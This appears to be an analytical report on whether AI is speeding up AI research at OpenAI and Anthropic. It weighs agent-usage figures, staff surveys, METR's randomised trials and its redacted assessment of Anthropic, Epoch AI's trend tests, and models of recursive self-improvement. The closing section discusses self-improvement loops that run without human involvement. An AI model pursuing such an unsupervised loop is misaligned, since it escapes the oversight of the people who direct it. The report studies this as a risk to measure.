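The average also depends on who counts as an active experimenter. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. If agents made it easy for a manager to run one experiment a month, the lab would run more experiments, but the average per active experimenter could fall.

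OpenAI's post contains one sign that part of the cycle has become shorter. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance declined in 2026 and one team stopped its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels and, as far as OpenAI knows, didn't move to another channel run by people. A researcher who once waited until the next day for help might now get a fix from an agent in minutes. But OpenAI gives no waiting times, so we can't tell whether this saves an hour per experiment or two days.

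### Counting the hours that agents work

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, and notes that the ratio does not establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. The ratio could mean that each researcher has about three agents running during office hours, or one running around the clock.

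The ratio was below 1 before June, so it more than tripled in under three months. This is a large change in how OpenAI works, but the ratio is a poor measure of research speed, because an agent that needs ten hours for a task adds five times as much to the total as one that needs two. If OpenAI's models became faster and researchers gave them the same tasks, the ratio would fall.

Spending has the same problem. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, now uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the 90th percentile is above $7,000. These amounts show how much agents cost, and perhaps how much they do, but not how soon researchers get results.

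Agents also have to wait for people. Over a recent six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. If an agent gets stuck at seven in the evening and the researcher sees it at nine the next morning, the 14-hour wait means that a task with two hours of agent work takes 16 hours. A lower intervention rate could therefore shorten the cycle even if the agents got no faster.

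OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a claim about capability rather than speed, since the definition sets no limit on how long the system may take.

Anthropic has published both numbers used in Little's law, but for agents' decisions rather than experiments. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August and made more than a billion decisions that month. That is at least 32 million decisions a day, so with each agent working on one at a time, the average decision took about 80 seconds or less. If Anthropic published the same two numbers for experiments, anyone could calculate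 its mean cycle time.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Merging means adding a finished change to the company's shared code. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The baseline is also a little unclear. Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic uses 2021–2025 instead of 2024 as the baseline for the eightfold increase, although its engineers' output had already begun to climb in 2025.

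Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Together, the two figures show that Claude's code mostly adds to what people write rather than replacing it. An engineer now merges 800 lines for every 100 she merged in 2024. If Claude writes 80% of those 800, she still writes 160 herself. Even if it writes 90%, she writes 80, roughly 20 fewer than in 2024.

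Some of those lines are surely useful. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents it as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes are a gain, but they didn't save four years of research time.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code.

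Amdahl's law gives a second reason to expect a smaller gain. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the work in ordinary software development. If engineers wrote code eight times as fast and everything else stayed the same, the whole process would be only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Coding's share of the work may be higher or lower at an AI lab. Anthropic expects that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

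### From 3x to 52x on a fixed task

The largest number in Anthropic's post comes from a test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

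The training code becomes 52 times faster, not the researcher or the lab. The same speedup in real experiments would cut the invented researcher's five days of computing to 2.3 hours, and her 10-day cycle to about 5.1 days. But frontier labs have already spent years making their training code efficient, so they have much less left to gain. When Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved one component of Gemini's training software, total training time fell by 1%. The test is therefore better evidence of Claude becoming more capable than of Anthropic's experiments becoming shorter.

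Another of Anthropic's examples comes closer to a whole research cycle. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They may have been slower or faster than the people, because 800 hours is 33 days for one agent but a little over three days for ten working in parallel. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

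The post's only direct claim about cycle time comes from an unnamed employee, who says that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. If this were true of most ideas at Anthropic, a 10-day cycle would now take a day. But Anthropic gives no data to support the claim, and it may apply only to small experiments that need little compute.

### Asking researchers how productive they are

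Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much more they get done with AI, and the answers have risen quickly.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported a productivity gain of 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. The LessWrong user wunan quotes an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, so a few of them must have given very high answers. In March 2026, 130 employees from research teams reported a median gain of about 4x with Mythos Preview. By October, staff estimated their productivity at about 12x on average with the best internal model, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

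The October figure comes from informal Slack polls that METR saw while assessing Anthropic that autumn. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

The March poll asked people to compare their output with AI models to what it would be without any, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. A researcher who used to work on one project and now runs four at once, each at the old speed, could truthfully answer 4x.

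Anthropic doesn't take these estimates at face value either, and expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below 4x. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in November that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He also said the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress.

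The difference matters for forecasts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a real fourfold productivity gain as a reason to expect very powerful AI much sooner.

### A survey whose lowest answer was "under 50%"

The wording of a survey can also push answers down. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%.

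Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question, so only 15 people had put the chance below 50%. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It still thought contacting only people with high answers could bias the result.

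The survey's title and introduction stated that the results would help decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing, too, might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a field of research. It recommended that Anthropic survey more people, use more neutral wording and include an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency or spending on research, which might reveal an acceleration earlier.

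METR's more basic objection, which better wording would not solve, was that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing an entry-level researcher. If AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed them while people chose the direction, respondents could still give reassuring answers to a survey about full replacement.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

METR has also run trials to measure how AI changes the time open-source developers spend on a task. The developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Between February and June 2025, tasks with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

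If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor, their median estimate of 4x in March 2026 would mean an actual speedup of a little under 3x. We have no strong reason to expect the same factor, since Anthropic's staff used much better models and probably had more practice with them. But the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, point to a modest gain:

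| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Eighteen percent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Even the best case in that interval, 38% less time, means working only 1.6 times as fast, far below what Anthropic's staff reported a few months later. Both intervals in the second trial are also consistent with no effect.

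But METR thinks the second trial probably understates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

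Leaving out even one such task can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI cuts the time by 10%, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 38 hours to about 18, or by 52%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

Agents have also made it hard to say how long a task takes. Developers told METR that they often worked on something else while an agent finished. Suppose a developer used to complete four two-hour tasks in an eight-hour day, one after another. With agents, she keeps three tasks going at once, and each takes three hours from start to finish, so she completes eight a day. A trial that measured elapsed time per task would show that AI had slowed her down, even though she now finishes twice as many tasks a day.

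### How much of the research Claude leads

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published the first results of its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to the company, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August.

The index uses the scale from Epoch AI's task map. At level 1, AI is occasionally convenient for looking something up, and at level 2 it speeds up parts of a task while a person does most of it. At level 3, AI does large pieces under close direction. At level 4 ("leads"), it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. In the earlier example, a level-3 assistant might write the training code for each of the two models after the researcher specified them. At level 4, she might ask whether putting hard problems late in training helps, then check the comparison the assistant returned.

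Globaia reports that Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of task and used Claude to rate how much of each one Claude did every month, on a scale whose top level is 5. The ratings were based on Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. From March to August, the monthly share of work at level 4 was 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. A year earlier, most had been at level 2.

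Anthropic also compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. The ratings were identical 59% of the time and within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task gave identical ratings only 35% of the time.

Claude's score doesn't necessarily mean it is a better judge than the employees, because a rater can score high by giving the most common answer. Suppose 60% of employees would rate a task 3, 20% would say 2 and 20% would say 4. Two employees picked at random would agree 44% of the time. A rater that always answers 3 would agree with them 60% of the time without knowing anything more about the task. The comparison also can't show whether Claude and the staff share a mistaken view of how much Claude does.

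One-level errors matter most between levels 3 and 4, because the headline share depends on that boundary. In August, at least 64% of the work was at level 3 and 26% at level 4. If those were the true shares and Claude misclassified a tenth of each level as the other, the measured share at level 4 would be about 30%, because more work would move up than down. That error of about 4 percentage points is much too small to explain the rise from 1% to 26%, but it is about as large as the increase from July to August.

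Even if the ratings were perfect, the index would measure who does the work, not how long it takes. Claude could take over a task and need just as long as a person, or a task could shrink from two days to two hours and stay at level 3. According to Globaia, Epoch AI's own ratings of typical lab work put writing code and launching runs at level 4, but choosing what to work on and allocating compute at level 1. The time people take to decide what to try could therefore still delay research.

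Anthropic has some evidence that Claude is getting better at deciding what to do next in research. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken what proved to be a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 to the researchers' choices 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so this does not mean that Claude usually has better judgment.

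### The figures by what they measure

Google DeepMind, Meta and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are not known to publish similar reports. Google has made isolated statements, such as that loops of AI agents sped up work on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but these don't form a series. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be compared because one company counts experiments per person and the other counts lines of code.

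| Figure | Who counted it, and how | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Models implement and test ideas about ten times faster | One unnamed employee, quoted by Anthropic | Cycle time, but without data |
| Tasks took 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones | METR, randomised trial | Time spent per task, which is only part of a cycle |
| Record experiments per active experimenter, August 2026 | OpenAI, internal tracking | Throughput per person |
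| 8x merged code per engineer | Anthropic, lines of code | Throughput of code |
| 4x output with Mythos Preview | Anthropic, poll of 130 research staff | Throughput, by self-estimate |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI, running time of agents | Effort |
| Claude leads 26% of AI research work | Globaia, reporting Anthropic's index | Effort, as a share of work that AI leads |
| Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed intervention | OpenAI, AI classifier | How independently agents work |
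| 52x faster training code | Anthropic, repeated test of new models | Capability on one task |
| 15 of 16 staff put the chance of replacing an entry-level researcher below 50% | METR, reviewing Anthropic's survey | Expected capability |

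## Has the pace of capability gains changed, and what did METR find inside Anthropic?

Release dates and paper counts leave out how much better the models became. The capability gained per year includes it, and it doesn't depend on how a lab divides its progress into releases:

capability gained per year = releases per year × mean gain per release

Four releases in a year that gain 4 points each add up to 16 points, as do eight that gain 2 points each. The total doesn't depend on how many releases it is split across, because it equals the last score minus the first.

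Labs have set new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a nearly constant rate since 2024. By the same formula, if the frontier accelerated over those years, the gain per record must have grown.

The weak point of this measure is its scale. Globaia's *The Acceleration* explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that the other scores follow from those two. A claim that progress has doubled assumes that the step from 160 to 170 is as large an improvement as the step from 130 to 140, but nobody can show that it is.

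### Epoch AI's tests for a break

Epoch AI has estimated that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Two straight lines nearly always fit a set of points better than one, so this alone doesn't prove that the pace changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested how well eight curves predicted scores that hadn't been used to fit them. Here *y* is the score and *t* is the time in years.

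| Curve | Formula | Pace it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, then a new constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one bend | Constant, or one change |
| Log-augmented linear | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
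| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)<sup>*p*</sup>, with *p* > 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e<sup>*ct*</sup> | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the test. They did this for four measures: the capability index, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), a combined mathematics score, and a score from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems.

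On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that labs have recently trained them on.

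A rising number of releases can't explain the result. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusion in a version of the test where it drew a straight line between successive records and used one value per day, so that a month with five releases counted no more than a month with one.

The tests give much weaker evidence about the exact size and shape of the change. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split lines, so the data fit either a single change of pace or a pace that keeps rising. The first fits used as few as four or five data points. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the tests could have missed a break there. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

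### Why AI probably didn't cause the first acceleration

AI coding tools could have caused the change in 2024 only if they were useful by then. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, popst objects that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI was any help to researchers at the labs. Citing anecdotes, popst dates that help to models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. The index sped up in April 2024, and 18 months later is October 2025, so even if popst is right about 2024, the objection doesn't apply to an acceleration that began in late 2025.

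The main rival explanation for 2024 is reinforcement learning. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that all major general-purpose models now used it to improve their reasoning. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since January, and the gains had come largely without bigger training runs.

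Such gains may not last, because the labs started with so little compute in reinforcement learning. Suppose a lab spends 1 unit of compute on reinforcement learning and 99 on the rest of training. Multiplying the 1 by ten raises the total by only 9%, to 109. The next tenfold increase raises it to 199, and the one after that to 1,099, more than five times as much. *METR Time Horizons* uses this reasoning to predict that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Bengio and his co-authors are more optimistic, and take the same gains as a sign that other clever training methods are probably still undiscovered.

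Epoch AI can't separate these causes either. Labs started using more reinforcement learning, let models spend more compute on each answer and trained them to reason in text, all within a few months.

The frontier can also speed up because a faster lab takes the lead. If one lab gains 10 points a year and a second lab, starting from behind, gains 20, the best score rises by 10 a year until the second lab overtakes and by 20 after that, though neither lab's pace has changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same effect in revenue. Growth in the combined revenue of frontier AI companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, largely because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, became a bigger part of the total. To find out whether a lab has accelerated, we need a series for that lab alone.

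### What Anthropic let METR see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains such a series. METR published the report on 5 November, after working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

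*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could examine. The list includes benchmark scores for internal models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in both main phases of training, training compute in many areas, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

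Some of the models in the data were unreleased, so no outsider could have included them in a trend. One was from 2022, and METR calls the three recent ones Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

In return for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks among what METR saw but couldn't describe. These would have been the most useful parts for estimating research speed.

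METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mainly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. A lab that moved compute from safety to capabilities could speed up without any help from AI. Globaia reports Anthropic's own figure that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. Moving all of that to capabilities would add only about 6% to the capabilities budget. But if safety had received 30% a year earlier, the drop to 6% would have raised the capabilities share from 70% to 94%, an increase of about a third. Without the earlier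 figure, we can't rule out such a shift.

### From 15 points a year to 29

METR's headline measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, according to Globaia's account of METR's chart. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier pace was exactly 15, that interval puts the current pace at roughly 22 to 42 points a year.

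At 15 points a year, 29 points would have taken almost two years. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year about equals its progress in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

With only the public models, thezvi concedes, one could still argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The newest, unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. But they are at the end of the trend line, where a few points affect the slope most, and nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

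Inconsistent dating could also distort a series that mixes released and unreleased models. If the older models were dated by release and the newest by the end of training, the latest gains would appear too early. With a two-month release lag, 14 months of progress would look like 12. A lab gaining a constant 15 points a year would then appear to gain 17.5 in a year, or 1.17 times as much. This mistake would explain less than a fifth of the increase that METR measured.

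The result is more sensitive to other choices in the analysis. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on those choices, according to Bot Mutiny. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

Adding other developers' models to the data lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Globaia summarises METR's two explanations for the difference. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, some of its later gains came from catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other labs had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, their old scores were too high, and 1.4 is too low.

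Epoch AI's records give some support to the first reading. Anthropic never led the index in 2025, but it was in front by November 2026. If, for example, Anthropic was 6 points behind in October 2025 and closed the gap within a year, 6 points of its 29-point gain would be catching up, and the other 23 would be about 1.5 times its old pace.

Scores of public models also suggest a smaller change. Globaia puts the best score on Epoch AI's index at 174 in November 2026, from Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. That gain of 24 points in a little over 15 months is about 19 points a year, roughly 1.3 times the 15 a year that Epoch AI had found for the period since April 2024. Globaia warns that the latest jump might be a one-off.

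METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate comes from most of the METR staff on the project, who still disagree among themselves. It draws on the redacted evidence as well as the index, so it is hard for outsiders to say whether 2 is too high. Someone with only the public numbers, 1.9 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 with the other labs, might reasonably settle on something between 1.5 and 2.

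### Was it just more compute?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic certainly used more compute in 2026 than in 2024, but a lab whose compute grows by the same factor every year should gain roughly the same number of index points each year. Compute would make the line steeper only if its growth sped up.

Compute would have had to grow much faster than before to explain the change by itself. As an illustration, if Anthropic's compute used to grow fourfold a year and this supplied 8 of the 15 points gained each year, compute would have to supply 22 points to raise the pace to 29 on its own. At 8 points for each fourfold increase, that means growing about 45-fold a year. METR had figures for training compute in many areas and would almost certainly have noticed such a change. Its public summary gives the conclusion but no compute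 figures, so readers can't repeat the check.

The conclusion also covers only training. A lab can use additional compute for experiments or for running the AI agents that help its researchers, and either might speed up the work. In the second case, treating compute and AI as competing explanations would be misleading, because the agents need compute to run.

### How the baseline changes the answer

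The ratio of 1.9 depends as much on the slow period as on the fast one. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of METR's report, gives an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason METR's estimate might be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20 points a year, 29 points a year would be only 1.45 times as fast.

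A much earlier baseline would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI found a pace of 8 points a year before April 2024, and 29 points would be more than three and a half times as fast, although the two indices aren't quite the same. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it leaves out nearly all of that slower period. This is sensible if the aim is to isolate what changed in late 2025, because the gains from the first reasoning models are then mostly counted as part of the old pace.

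How the break date was chosen also matters. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the one with the largest change will find a change even in random data, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that search. October 2025 has some independent support, though, because popst thinks AI became useful to researchers at the labs around then.

METR also says the estimate could be too high because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers. It could be too low because some growth rates may have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already answer almost everything correctly. This makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

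### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Anthropic's progress would then be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast with AI as without it. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall acceleration is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3.

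METR's finding is also compatible with Anthropic's August Risk Report because the two use different baselines. In the report, Anthropic said it did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR compares the pace in October with an earlier period. A lab can move at twice its earlier pace and still be only 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

The evidence for the 80% is indirect. METR excluded faster growth in training compute. Staff interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but METR found them hard to interpret. Researchers said AI mainly assists them and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though they described "signs of life".

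METR had not expected a clear acceleration. Each further improvement usually takes more effort than the last, and progress depends heavily on compute, so an acceleration would have required remarkable growth in the other inputs. The fact that METR changed its mind is some evidence of an acceleration, especially since the evidence that persuaded it is mostly hidden. METR also saw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

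### Anthropic's own estimates and its reply

Anthropic reported an acceleration before METR did. It estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. The three estimates don't show that Anthropic sped up during the autumn, because the first is only a lower limit and METR's confidence interval contains all three.

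METR (2026) also contributed a short evaluation to the Opus 5.5 card, assessing whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR had ten business days of access for capability tests and used five tasks, including a restricted version of the nanoGPT speedrun. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they are much less informative about how much it helps a company's researchers, which is why METR's later access to internal data was so valuable.

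METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that, judging from the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

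Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic on the day of publication, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had reached them completely independently. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would have damaged Anthropic commercially and shown other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also promised that Anthropic's forthcoming analysis would cover where the company stands against its safety policy.

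Both of his reasons could be sincere, but the first gives Anthropic an incentive to redact anything valuable, whether or not it is dangerous. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Evidence of rapid progress might help the sale, but evidence of a crossed safety threshold might not.

### A faster pace without a shorter cycle

If METR is right, Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast. Its experiments may still take as long as they used to. Leaving aside gains from larger training runs, and treating the gains from different ideas as if they simply add up, we can write:

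capability gained per year = experiments finished per year × share accepted × gain per accepted idea

By Little's law, a hypothetical lab that runs 20 experiments at a time, each taking 10 days, finishes 2 a day, or 730 a year. If it accepts 2% of them and each accepted idea adds 1 point, it gains about 15 points a year. It can reach 29 points a year in several ways.

| What changes | Under way | Cycle time | Share accepted | Points per accepted idea | Points per year |
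|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 20 | 10 days | 2% | 1 | 15 |
| Faster experiments | 20 | 5 days | 2% | 1 | 29 |
| More experiments at once | 40 | 10 days | 2% | 1 | 29 |
| Better choice of ideas | 20 | 10 days | 4% | 1 | 29 |
| Larger gains per idea | 20 | 10 days | 2% | 2 | 29 |
| Faster experiments, but fewer good ideas left | 20 | 5 days | 1% | 1 | 15 |

Cycle time falls in only one of the four rows that reach 29. In the last row, cycle time halves but the pace doesn't change, so a constant pace doesn't show that cycle time has stayed the same either.

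AI assistance could produce any of these changes. METR's public list of the data it examined includes headcount, lines of code and algorithmic efficiency, but not how long experiments take.

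## What would a lasting fall in cycle time imply for recursive self-improvement?

If a lab's cycle time fell by half and stayed there, we would know that the lab gets answers faster. People often infer recursive self-improvement from this, but they can mean three things by it. They may mean that AI sped up research once, as a better programming tool would, that faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, or that this loop runs without people.

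A one-time speed-up is the easiest to show. This requires comparing similar experiments from before and after, and checking that extra chips or staff didn't cause the difference. Anthropic's safety policy requires only a one-time speed-up for its threshold of dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model line crosses the threshold when its capabilities improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. A lab could cross it and then stay at exactly twice the old pace. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

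To show that a feedback loop exists, we need evidence that newer models help researchers more than older ones did, and that the extra help outweighs whatever makes further progress harder. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that tests the first condition. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. People using Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and it can't show whether help from Opus 4.6 made Fable 5 arrive any sooner.

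To demonstrate a self-improvement loop that runs without people, a lab would have to show complete research cycles, from choosing an idea to judging whether it worked, in which nobody intervened and the resulting model was still better than the previous one.

### When each cycle is shorter than the last

A simple model shows why a shrinking cycle isn't enough for a feedback loop. Let each cycle last *q* times as long as the one before it and add *g* times as much capability. Pace is gain divided by time, so

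pace of the next cycle = pace of this cycle × *g*/*q*

Progress accelerates only if *g* is larger than *q*.

Suppose the first cycle takes 10 weeks and *q* is 0.8. The next three cycles take 8, 6.4 and 5.1 weeks, and the 31st takes about two hours. Infinitely many cycles would fit into 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50 weeks, but that would not necessarily be an intelligence explosion. If *g* is also 0.8, each cycle's gain shrinks as fast as its length, so the lab progresses at a constant pace. Its total gain over the 50 weeks is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times the gain from the first 10 weeks.

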